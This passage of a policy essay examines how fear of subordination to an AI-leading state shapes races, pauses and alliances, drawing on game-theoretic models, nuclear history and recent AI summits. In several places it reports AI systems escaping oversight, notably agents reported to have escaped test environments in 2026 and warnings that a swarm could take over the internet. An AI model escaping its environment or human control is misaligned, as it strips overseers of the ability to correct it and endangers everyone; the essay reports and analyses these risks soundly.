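Each then does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint can last once they establish it. The gap between V₁ and V₂ plays the same role as W. If x is 18 percent, as the numbers in Roussel's example imply, restraint is stable only if the expected cost exceeds 32 percent of that gap. Halving the gap would halve the required cost.

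In Roussel's model, a state that is frightened enough of catastrophe will pause by itself, but in the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however high the risk. Once one country accelerates, both face the full risk regardless of which reaches AGI first, so the other gains no safety by holding back.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in the last stage of a race even an enormous catastrophe would not deter anyone. Each state compares deploying AGI first with watching its rival deploy it. Since a catastrophe would hit both equally, its size cancels out of the comparison. A state deploys once the value of AGI reaches

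V = I / [(1 − 2S)π],

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and S is the loser's share of its value. The size of the catastrophe does not appear in the formula.

This follows from Tan's assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy AGI that is just as dangerous, which leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Roussel's model is more relevant while states still have time to agree, and Tan's if they have not agreed by the time one of them is about to finish. Both suggest that treating the loser better would help. In Tan's formula, giving the loser a quarter of the value doubles the threshold for deployment compared with giving it nothing. If the loser gets half, the pressure to go first disappears.

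Tan also describes a motive for racing that a promise of fair treatment would not remove. A state may believe that it is more careful than its rival, and the worse a catastrophe would be, the more important it then seems to build AGI first. Each government would need evidence about the other's safety practices to weaken this motive, which is another reason why refusing inspection is dangerous.

### What the models leave out

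Roussel's model has two players and one move, but Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would make a pause harder, as in Armstrong's model. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a contest between several players and finds that they can all develop a technology recklessly even if each cares much more about avoiding destruction than about winning. So a third country with a real chance of leading would probably make cooperation on safety harder.

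Real governments can also change course as they learn what others are doing. Abraham and colleagues include this in a second version of their model, where countries choose again each round until one reaches AGI. If one country breaks an agreement, the other can respond by accelerating permanently. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A country that expects AGI within months has less to fear, because it could cheat and win before the other had time to respond. The threat also fails if the other country doesn't notice the cheating.

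Neither model includes middle powers. Countries such as Germany and South Korea are not racing to build superintelligence, so lowering their fear would not directly change either leading state's decision. But they can affect how much the leading states trust each other, because their chip and trade records would help each one check whether the other had paused. If their governments withheld these records for fear of domination, each leading state would be less sure of the other and more likely to race. A guarantee to an ally could therefore support a pause even if the ally has no superintelligence project to stop.

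### How the same fear could lead states to seek limits

Fear of subordination could also make states more eager to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also make racing a terrible idea, because the race could provoke a war, the superintelligence could escape human control, or a few people in the winning country could gain power over everyone else in it. States that recognise these dangers should prefer mutual restraint, and should race only if they expect others to.

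The argument is most persuasive for states that have no chance of winning. Germany would share the risk of catastrophe from a race, and the best it could hope for is that the winner stays in control of its AI and treats Germany well. A limit on both leading states would protect Germany from losing control of its future to a machine or to another government. Even frightened rivals can cooperate to some extent, because no state gains if another loses control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

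But a weaker state and a leading state may want different limits. In Roussel's model, a pause makes superintelligence safe, but somebody still wins afterwards. A leader with a 90 percent chance of winning has good reason to accept a pause if its rival does too, because it keeps its lead and avoids the risk of catastrophe. Germany would also be safer from catastrophe, but if W were 1 it would be just as subordinate at the end. A government that feared subordination as much as loss of control would want a lasting limit, or a say in when to lift it.

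The leading state would lose much more from a lasting cap on AI than from a short pause, so it might propose limits that slowed everyone for a while but left its own models and data centres ahead. Weaker states would then have good reason to see the proposal as a way to lock in that lead, and the leading state could lose the support of the governments that most wanted a limit.

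## Has the fear of another state's monopoly blocked cooperation before?

Fear of another state's monopoly has helped block cooperation before, but it is hard to find a case where it was the only cause. The Soviet Union rejected the first plan to control atomic weapons, arguing that it would protect an American monopoly. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Both countries also had other reasons to want a bomb. Nearly every other country accepted the treaty, even though it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from having them.

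Governments often complain about monopoly in AI diplomacy, but so far they have mostly negotiated voluntary declarations. No government has yet had to accept or refuse a binding international limit on frontier AI, so the fear of another state's monopoly has had few chances to block cooperation.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, offered the UN Atomic Energy Commission a plan for giving them up. A new international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities, such as making bomb fuel, and would license and inspect the rest.

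In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the United States act last. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working and penalties for violators were in place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would give up its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. Baruch argued that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before it gave up a winning weapon.

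Baruch also wanted to suspend the veto power of the UN Security Council's five permanent members so that none of them could block its own punishment. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains why this order favoured the United States. An early step was a survey of Soviet resources, which would have made the Soviet Union reveal secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. The United States could then have abandoned the process partway through and lost little, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order.

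| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with | A control authority and a survey of raw materials | A ban on making, storing and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months of the ban taking effect |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| Main risk while the plan takes effect | The United States keeps its bombs and stops halfway | The Soviet Union builds bombs in secret |

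The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the American plan in a speech on 29 October 1946 (UN General Assembly, *Forty-second Plenary Meeting*, 1946). He said its aim was "the monopolistic possession of the atomic bomb" behind controls that were international only "in outward appearance". He also said that no monopoly would last, because scientists "cannot be shut up in a box and kept under lock and key".

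The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records a more specific complaint from Gromyko two years later. He objected that Baruch had set out detailed controls on raw materials but no date for inspecting the plants that made nuclear fuel. The Soviet Union had proposed in 1947 that inspection of those plants begin as soon as a treaty took effect. It had also accepted amendments to set up the inspectorate first and to inspect mines and plants at the same time. These concessions suggest that the order of steps was a real concern as well as a good debating point, but they did not address the dispute over the veto.

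The American fear was just as reasonable, and each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history, adds that the United States was reluctant to give up its main deterrent because it was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe.

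American officials had considered ways to share the risk more evenly. A State Department plan of December 1945 would have let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. The report on which Baruch based his plan proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. But this would have protected the Soviet Union only once the plants were running, and it was worried about the years before then.

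The commission approved the plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

### Stalin's own bomb

The main rival explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and no plan would have changed his mind. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko had no doubt forty years later that Stalin would have continued whatever the negotiators offered.

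Documents from Stalin's archive show that he took the negotiations seriously, at least as a contest for opinion. In October 1946 the Soviet scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. The Wilson Center cautions that this does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

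Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the US administration had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, as was the Soviet Union. They call the failure of the negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

However, Stalin's bomb programme and his fear of an American monopoly are only partly separate explanations for the plan's failure. He began the crash effort in the month that the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Gromyko also recalled that Stalin knew "Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Fear of an American monopoly may therefore have doomed the plan before Baruch wrote it, by persuading Stalin that he needed his own bomb. A fairer order of steps seems unlikely to have rescued the plan in 1946.

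### Britain and the McMahon Act

The United States cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain even though Britain had been a partner in the American bomb project. Britain had started its own programme early in the war, then moved its scientists into the American one. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it. In November 1945 Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada that called for "full and effective cooperation".

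The two leaders soon disagreed about what those words meant. Britain wanted help with a reactor to make plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to the results. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history by Arneson, records that American officials refused because Britain would be dangerously exposed in a future war and because a new deal might compromise the UN talks on international control of atomic energy.

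The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. The historian Andrew Brown notes that anyone who passed on civilian or military "restricted data" could face the death penalty, and that the United States considered the law to have replaced all the wartime agreements.

On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Attlee had written a few weeks earlier that the Americans must not think Britain was helpless without them, because it could manage alone and would do so "if necessary". The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, reportedly said, "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs," and wanted a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history, traces Bevin's words to an official's recollection in 1982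 and notes that the minutes of the January meeting are more measured. In the same recollection, Bevin expressed the fear of subordination directly, saying that he did not want any later foreign secretary to be talked to as the American secretary of state had just talked to him.

Britain might well have built the bomb without the McMahon Act. Officials were drawing up contingency plans for plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the Act. That November, Churchill told Parliament he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. Ministers were also worried about the Soviet Union, and NATO did not yet exist. A speaker interviewed in WGBH's *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information* remembered the programme as "a perfectly natural development" for a country that had just won a war and stood at the centre of the Commonwealth. The Act probably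 made the decision more urgent and removed the main alternative, relying on a shared Anglo-American programme.

Britain still supported international control after being cut off. It was one of the ten countries that voted for the Baruch Plan on 31 December 1946, and ministers approved the British bomb eight days later. An ally that fears dependence can publicly support the leading state's safety proposal while preparing for it to fail.

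Britain also had uranium ore to trade. From July 1946 the two countries split newly available ore equally, and it piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States reopened negotiations, partly to obtain the British stock. Under the agreement of January 1948, the United States received most of the ore and Britain received information in nine areas, though less than it wanted. Full nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

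Something similar happened in June 2026, when an order cut off every foreigner's access to Anthropic's Fable 5, including that of the British testers who had helped make it safer. That order lasted only 18 days, while the McMahon Act kept Britain out for more than a decade. In both cases, Britain's earlier contribution gave it no enforceable right to access.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

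The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the strongest evidence that states will accept an unequal agreement. Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants.

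In return, the others keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties promise "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The exchange is lopsided because the ban applies at once and can be checked, while the promise to negotiate has no deadline.

India objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start. It had supported a 1965 UN resolution that called for balanced obligations between countries with and without nuclear weapons, and it did not think the treaty met that standard. In 1967 its negotiator in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries without the bomb could tolerate a "nuclear weapons apartheid" but not an "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. He seems to have been more worried about losing access to a useful technology than about the great powers' arsenals. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian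 prime minister, used the apartheid comparison again in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an essay defending the nuclear tests India had carried out that May.

Concern for its security is a simpler explanation for India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. The treaty would have confirmed China as a nuclear power and permanently denied India the same status. In 1967 India sent an envoy to Moscow, Washington and London to ask for protection against nuclear attack, but he came back without a firm guarantee. A treaty that treated all countries equally but left China with its bomb for another 20 years might have been just as unacceptable to India. India's scientists and many of its politicians also wanted to keep the option of building a bomb for prestige.

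West Germany had similar complaints but still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Franz Josef Strauss, one of its leading conservatives, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles, which had disarmed Germany after the First World War. German industry feared that inspectors would steal its secrets and that American reactor companies, which would not be inspected, would have an advantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same international inspectors, and Britain made a similar offer.

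West Germany had other reasons to sign besides the offer. Willy Brandt's new government wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, and American nuclear weapons already protected the country. But Johnson's concession answered a specific complaint and required little of the United States, and it shows that a leading state can reduce the fear of unequal treatment without giving up its lead. India asked for a much larger commitment, a promise to defend it, and did not get it.

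The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 parties. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Most countries had no realistic prospect of building a bomb and gained from knowing that their neighbours would not build one either. Resentment remains, however. In 2017, after the nuclear powers had kept their arsenals for decades, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power has joined.

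### What changes when the technology is AI

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons to be careful when comparing AI with nuclear technology. States controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas companies lead in AI. The danger of an atomic bomb was obvious after Hiroshima, while concern about losing control of AI depends more on theory. Nuclear work was also easier to monitor from outside than AI work is.

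Another difference could make the fear of monopoly stronger with AI than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, having more of them adds little to its security, so Britain and China could make themselves fairly secure with small arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful, so a country that accepts second place might keep falling further behind.

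AI also has far more economic value than nuclear technology had in the 1940s, so states lose more if they are excluded. That value also makes official statements harder to interpret, because a government that complains about monopoly may just want to sell or buy more AI.

### China's warnings about a few countries controlling AI

Chinese leaders describe AI monopoly in terms like Molotov's, but they have usually joined international talks. On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He mentioned chip shortages and restrictions on the exchange of talent, both of which China blames largely on the United States. He then proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based in Shanghai. In November, President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific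 leaders in South Korea, where he said AI should be a "public good for the international community".

China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, connects the complaint more closely to safety rules. It supports testing and risk assessment for AI but opposes "forming exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' development of the technology. China therefore did not oppose safety rules in general, but it rejected rules written by a small group that excluded it.

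China would have good reason to make these speeches even if it did not fear American domination. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models and would benefit from rules that kept such models legal and popular. China also wants the United States to relax its export controls on chips, and a headquarters in Shanghai would give it more influence over standards. The speeches are evidence that China thinks other countries fear American domination and will therefore be receptive to the message.

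### The Paris and New Delhi summits

Britain held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Later hosts broadened the agenda, and France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its priorities included narrowing digital divides and avoiding market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He said the United States was the leader in AI and that the administration planned "to keep it that way".

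Vance also appealed to the fear of subordination, but directed it at China. He warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Unlike Molotov, who had attacked a monopoly on behalf of the weaker state, Vance spoke for the leading state and offered other countries a choice of whom to depend on.

The American refusal fits better with domestic politics and commercial interest than with a weaker state's resistance to domination, since the new administration had promised to remove regulations on AI companies. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing. A spokesperson said the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security. Some British critics suspected that the government was following Washington, which it denied. A Labour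 MP told reporters that Britain had little room to be anything but "downstream of the US", and that American companies might stop working with the British safety institute if Britain seemed too restrictive. If that influenced the decision, dependence on the leading state weakened cooperation by making an ally go along with it, rather than by causing the resentment seen in India.

India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first of the series in a developing country, and its emphasis moved further from catastrophic risk towards access, skills and computing power. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the summit that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". More than 80 countries endorsed the voluntary final declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. But the head of the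 American delegation, Michael Kratsios, also said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The New Delhi declaration contains no obligations, so signing it can mean little. More developing countries joined as the talks moved towards what they wanted, but less time was left for the dangers that had prompted the series.

### Complaints from developing countries

Developing countries have good grounds to say that other countries write the rules for AI. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. In July 2025 President Lula of Brazil told a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries.

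The more pointed complaint is that safety rules would entrench the leaders. A licence that required expensive tests would burden a Kenyan start-up far more than Google. Limits on open-weight models would deprive poorer countries of the systems they can most easily afford and adapt. Nuclear export controls drew a similar complaint. After India used technology from a civilian programme in its 1974 nuclear test, the main suppliers agreed to restrict nuclear exports. Many developing countries saw this as a retreat from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

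However, most official statements from developing countries ask for access and a say, and do not reject safety rules as such. This is closer to Trivedi's position in 1967 than to Molotov's in 1946. It implies that offering these countries models, training and computing power could win their support for many safety measures, although a country that cannot build frontier AI gives up little by agreeing to limit it.

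### Cooperation that has continued

Several of the least powerful countries have joined the leaders in shared safety projects, which suggests that fear of monopoly is not already blocking this work. Since 2024 a network of government AI safety institutes has brought together the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France, the European Union and Kenya. In July 2025 members published the results of their third joint exercise, in which they tested AI agents in several languages for problems such as leaking private data. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, but the joint testing has continued since the United States refused to sign the summit statement in Paris.

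This is weak evidence about harder kinds of cooperation, because governments can compare test methods without giving up secrets or slowing anyone down. The network also does not include China, the state with the most reason to fear an American monopoly.

Chinese officials have their own reasons to want limits. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Xi also discussed AI with Trump that month. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but its publication suggests that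 the Party cares about more than catching up.

Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they add that AI development lacks the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain if the US government believes it must outrun China. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated a foreign threat.

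If they are right, fear of an American monopoly has not yet pushed China into the all-out catch-up effort that the race models predict for a frightened state that is behind. The qualification about public behaviour matters, though, because in 1946 the Soviet Union called for a complete ban on atomic weapons while its crash programme continued in secret. A secret programme to build superintelligence would be harder to hide, because it would need very large data centres, but China's public statements can't show whether it has one.

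### Measuring the fear

No survey or set of interviews appears to have asked officials how much they fear subordination to a state that leads in AI, or whether that fear would make them refuse inspections or limits. The 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite asked 2,778 AI experts about the technology and its risks, so it doesn't measure how governments see one another.

The closest measure of the public's fear of domination is a survey about trust. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 percent trusted the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Neither leading state can count on foreign publics to trust its rules, but the figures do not measure how many people fear domination, because people may also distrust a government they think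 is careless, incompetent or too close to its companies.

Without such data, the best way to separate fear from other motives is to see how a government responds to an offer to remove the cause of its fear. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after the United States agreed to inspections of its own civilian plants. Britain kept its bomb even after full cooperation resumed in 1958, so it evidently wanted more than access to American technology. Gromyko's recollection suggests that no offer would have satisfied Stalin.

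A similar offer on AI might guarantee an ally access to frontier models, or allow inspection of American as well as Chinese data centres. A government that feared subordination should then become easier to negotiate with, while one that mainly wanted to protect its own AI companies would probably find a new objection. Neither leading state is known to have made such an offer.

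## Should an ally trust the leading state to protect its interests?

American allies such as Germany and Japan have good reasons to want the United States, rather than China, to win the AI race. They have weaker reasons to count on American protection afterwards. The United States protects its allies partly because it needs them, and superintelligence could end that need. Several allied governments have responded by signing technology agreements with the United States while funding alternatives at home.

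### The case for backing the leader

In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that democracies should lead in superintelligence by years rather than months. He claimed that whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage. He thought that China could still compete, and that a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. He argued that a long democratic lead would keep the technology out of a dictator's hands and leave time for safety work that nobody could do in a close race.

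Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, followed by a non-proliferation regime, according to *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essay. In the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner wanted to offer a wider group of countries, including some that were not democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would not build their own.

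The 1943 Quebec Agreement is an odd model to offer an ally. Three years later, the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American atomic information. In January 1948, Britain gave up its right of consent over the use of atomic weapons as part of a deal that restored some of that information.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a similar "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering the benefits to "a wider and wider group of countries" (the carrot), as quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. In return, these countries would support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually find this a better deal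 than competing.

An ally can accept the argument without admiring the United States. Germany cannot win the race, and the race will probably continue with or without its help. If so, it makes sense for Germany to help the side with elections, independent courts and companies that want German customers. There is also some historical evidence for trusting the United States. For four years it was the only country with atomic bombs, and in that time it paid for much of western Europe's recovery and helped to found NATO.

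Neither coalition exists yet. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technology forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of the political proposals had made no progress. No coordinated democratic coalition had formed, and the United States had loosened its export controls.

### Amodei's position in 2026

Amodei has since described in more detail what members of a coalition would receive, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against attacks that use AI. They would also share intelligence gathered with AI, and approve new drugs under common rules so that medicines spread faster. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. Over time, the coalition would try to make membership more attractive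 and staying outside less so.

Each member of the coalition would keep "full authority over its own affairs". This would protect a German government from orders by the coalition, but the American government would also keep full authority over American AI. The plan gives Germany no vote on how the United States uses its best models. Amodei also compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines. He is warning about China, but a German army three years behind would be just as helpless against the American one.

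Amodei does worry about what democracies might do with such power. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wrote in January 2026 that his main concern about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button". His June proposals would give courts and legislatures oversight of autonomous weapons and ban their domestic use. These safeguards would protect Americans much more than Germans.

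By September Amodei had decided that AI companies needed to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out a three-step plan. AI companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Allied governments could help with the second and third steps, but none of the steps guarantees them access or protection. Amodei presents the plan as a way to slow down without giving up "the United States' lead in AI".

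The size of its lead limits how much the United States can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects could pull ahead and "militarily dominate democracies". Amodei kept to this position in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted talks with China while the United States maintained its export controls.

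### The Vassal's Wager

Researchers who want to stop the race to superintelligence call the strategy of backing a leader the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power that cannot compete allies itself with the United States or China and hopes its patron wins. The strategy works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps it under control and avoids a devastating war with its rival. The patron must then also respect its ally, which could do nothing if the patron chose to violate its sovereignty.

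Even if each of these conditions is likely, all four together may not be. The percentages below are only illustrative, and each assumes that the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Chance | Chance that everything so far goes right |
|---|---|---|
| The patron builds superintelligence first | 70% | 70% |
| It keeps the superintelligence under control | 80% | 56% |
| It avoids a great-power war | 85% | 48% |
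| It respects its ally | 70% | 33% |

Even if each condition had a more optimistic 90 percent chance of holding, the ally would still face a one-in-three risk that at least one would fail. To be 90 percent confident that all of them would hold, it would need to be about 97 percent confident of each.

The last condition also differs from the other three because the patron has to keep meeting it. If each presidential term carried a 5 percent risk of an exploitative government, as in the earlier example, the chance of 48 years of good treatment would be 54 percent. Using 54 percent instead of 70 lowers the final result from 33 percent to 26.

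A poor chance can still be the best one available, however. Loss of control or a great-power war would harm neutral countries too, so an ally needs to know how much better it would do than if it stayed neutral. Suppose a neutral country had a 50 percent chance of good treatment from whichever state won. An ally might have a 70 percent chance from its patron, but only 20 percent from its patron's rival. If either winner had the same 68 percent chance (0.80 × 0.85) of avoiding both disasters, the chances of a good outcome would be

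neutral: 0.68 × 0.5 = 34 percent

allied: 0.68 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 37 percent.

On these numbers, taking sides makes little difference. The ally would gain much more if the chances of avoiding loss of control and of avoiding war each rose to 95 percent, which would bring its total to about 50 percent. So the effect of an ally's support on the race matters a great deal. Dutch machines and Japanese materials might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down safely, or they might convince China that it has to act before it is too late.

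An ally's bet on the leading state looks worst if access to AI determines almost everything else. If progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the ally will still have trade, diplomacy and perhaps other allies to fall back on, and backing the leader will be much more like joining an ordinary alliance.

### Tegmark's objection to the entente

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the second condition would fail. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the entente is flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and that it is against America's own security interests. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. His reason is that nobody is on course to learn how to control such a system in time. If he is right, choosing the right patron would not help an ally.

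In a later post, Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely". He says people in this camp think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own group built it. Allied governments have to ask whether that group includes them, because an American who says "we" must win may mean the democracies, the United States or a single company.

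Amodei replies that AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The disagreement is largely about whether a lead gives enough time. Amodei estimates that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months. If the United States can slow down only by the length of its lead, it cannot get that year or two without China's cooperation. Amodei is the entente's leading advocate, but his estimate gives allies a reason to press for an agreement with China as well as an American victory.

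Amodei's view of the dangers also makes it hard to be confident that the leading state could control its AI. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments in the summer of 2026, he worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control and his assumption, when he discusses China, that it will remain an obedient tool of the state. An ally that expects superintelligence to obey Washington makes the same assumption.

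Other critics object to the coalition itself. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and pointed to America's recent use of force abroad. Ryan (2026) replied to the June essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, arguing that AI governance cannot stop at one group of democracies. Kenya and Bangladesh would share the risks whether or not they joined, and a coalition that tried to make staying outside less attractive would put pressure on them too.

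### Abandonment and entrapment

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that every ally has. One is abandonment, where its partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when it matters. The other is entrapment, where its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it shares only partly or not at all.

Allies fear being abandoned and fear being drawn into a partner's war, and reducing one fear usually increases the other. A state that worries about abandonment can show loyalty, but its partner may then take more risks because it is sure of support. Before the First World War, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia because it feared losing its only reliable ally. A state that keeps its distance is less likely to end up in someone else's war, but it gives its partner less reason to defend it.

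Snyder thought American allies in the Cold War had relatively little reason to fear abandonment. The United States could not let the Soviet Union take West Germany, so it would defend West Germany out of self-interest. Allies could therefore disagree openly with Washington and still count on its protection. They worried more about being drawn into an American war.

During an AI race, allies have reason to fear that the United States will abandon them. It needs their chips and machines while China is close behind, but it can now abandon them without breaking a defence treaty. It could give them last year's model or cut off their citizens' access, as it did in June 2026. Because so many services may depend on the model, this could hurt an ally even in peacetime.

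Entrapment could also begin before any fighting. An ally that joins American export controls can expect Chinese retaliation against its companies. A preventive Chinese attack might target Taiwan or American interests, according to a 2025 FP Analytics report that Bauschard cites. Japan and South Korea host American bases, so they could be drawn into a war over data centres in the United States.

If the United States then won outright, entrapment in a great-power war would become much less likely, because no rival could fight one. An ally might still have to help enforce American decisions that it opposed. The United States could also abandon an ally much more easily, because there would be no rival like the Soviet Union for the ally to join. For the same reason, the ally could not threaten to change sides. Keeping its distance would no longer make it safer, and staying loyal would give it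 little protection, because the United States would not need its support.

### Would a leader with superintelligence still need allies?

The United States needs allies now. Its largest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the country's output, according to a June 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment. The report describes the American lead as fragile because of crowded power grids, slow permits and political opposition to data centres. Allies can offer sites and electricity as well as chips. Carnegie wants democracies to approve each other's infrastructure projects faster and to do joint research on the safety and security of frontier AI.

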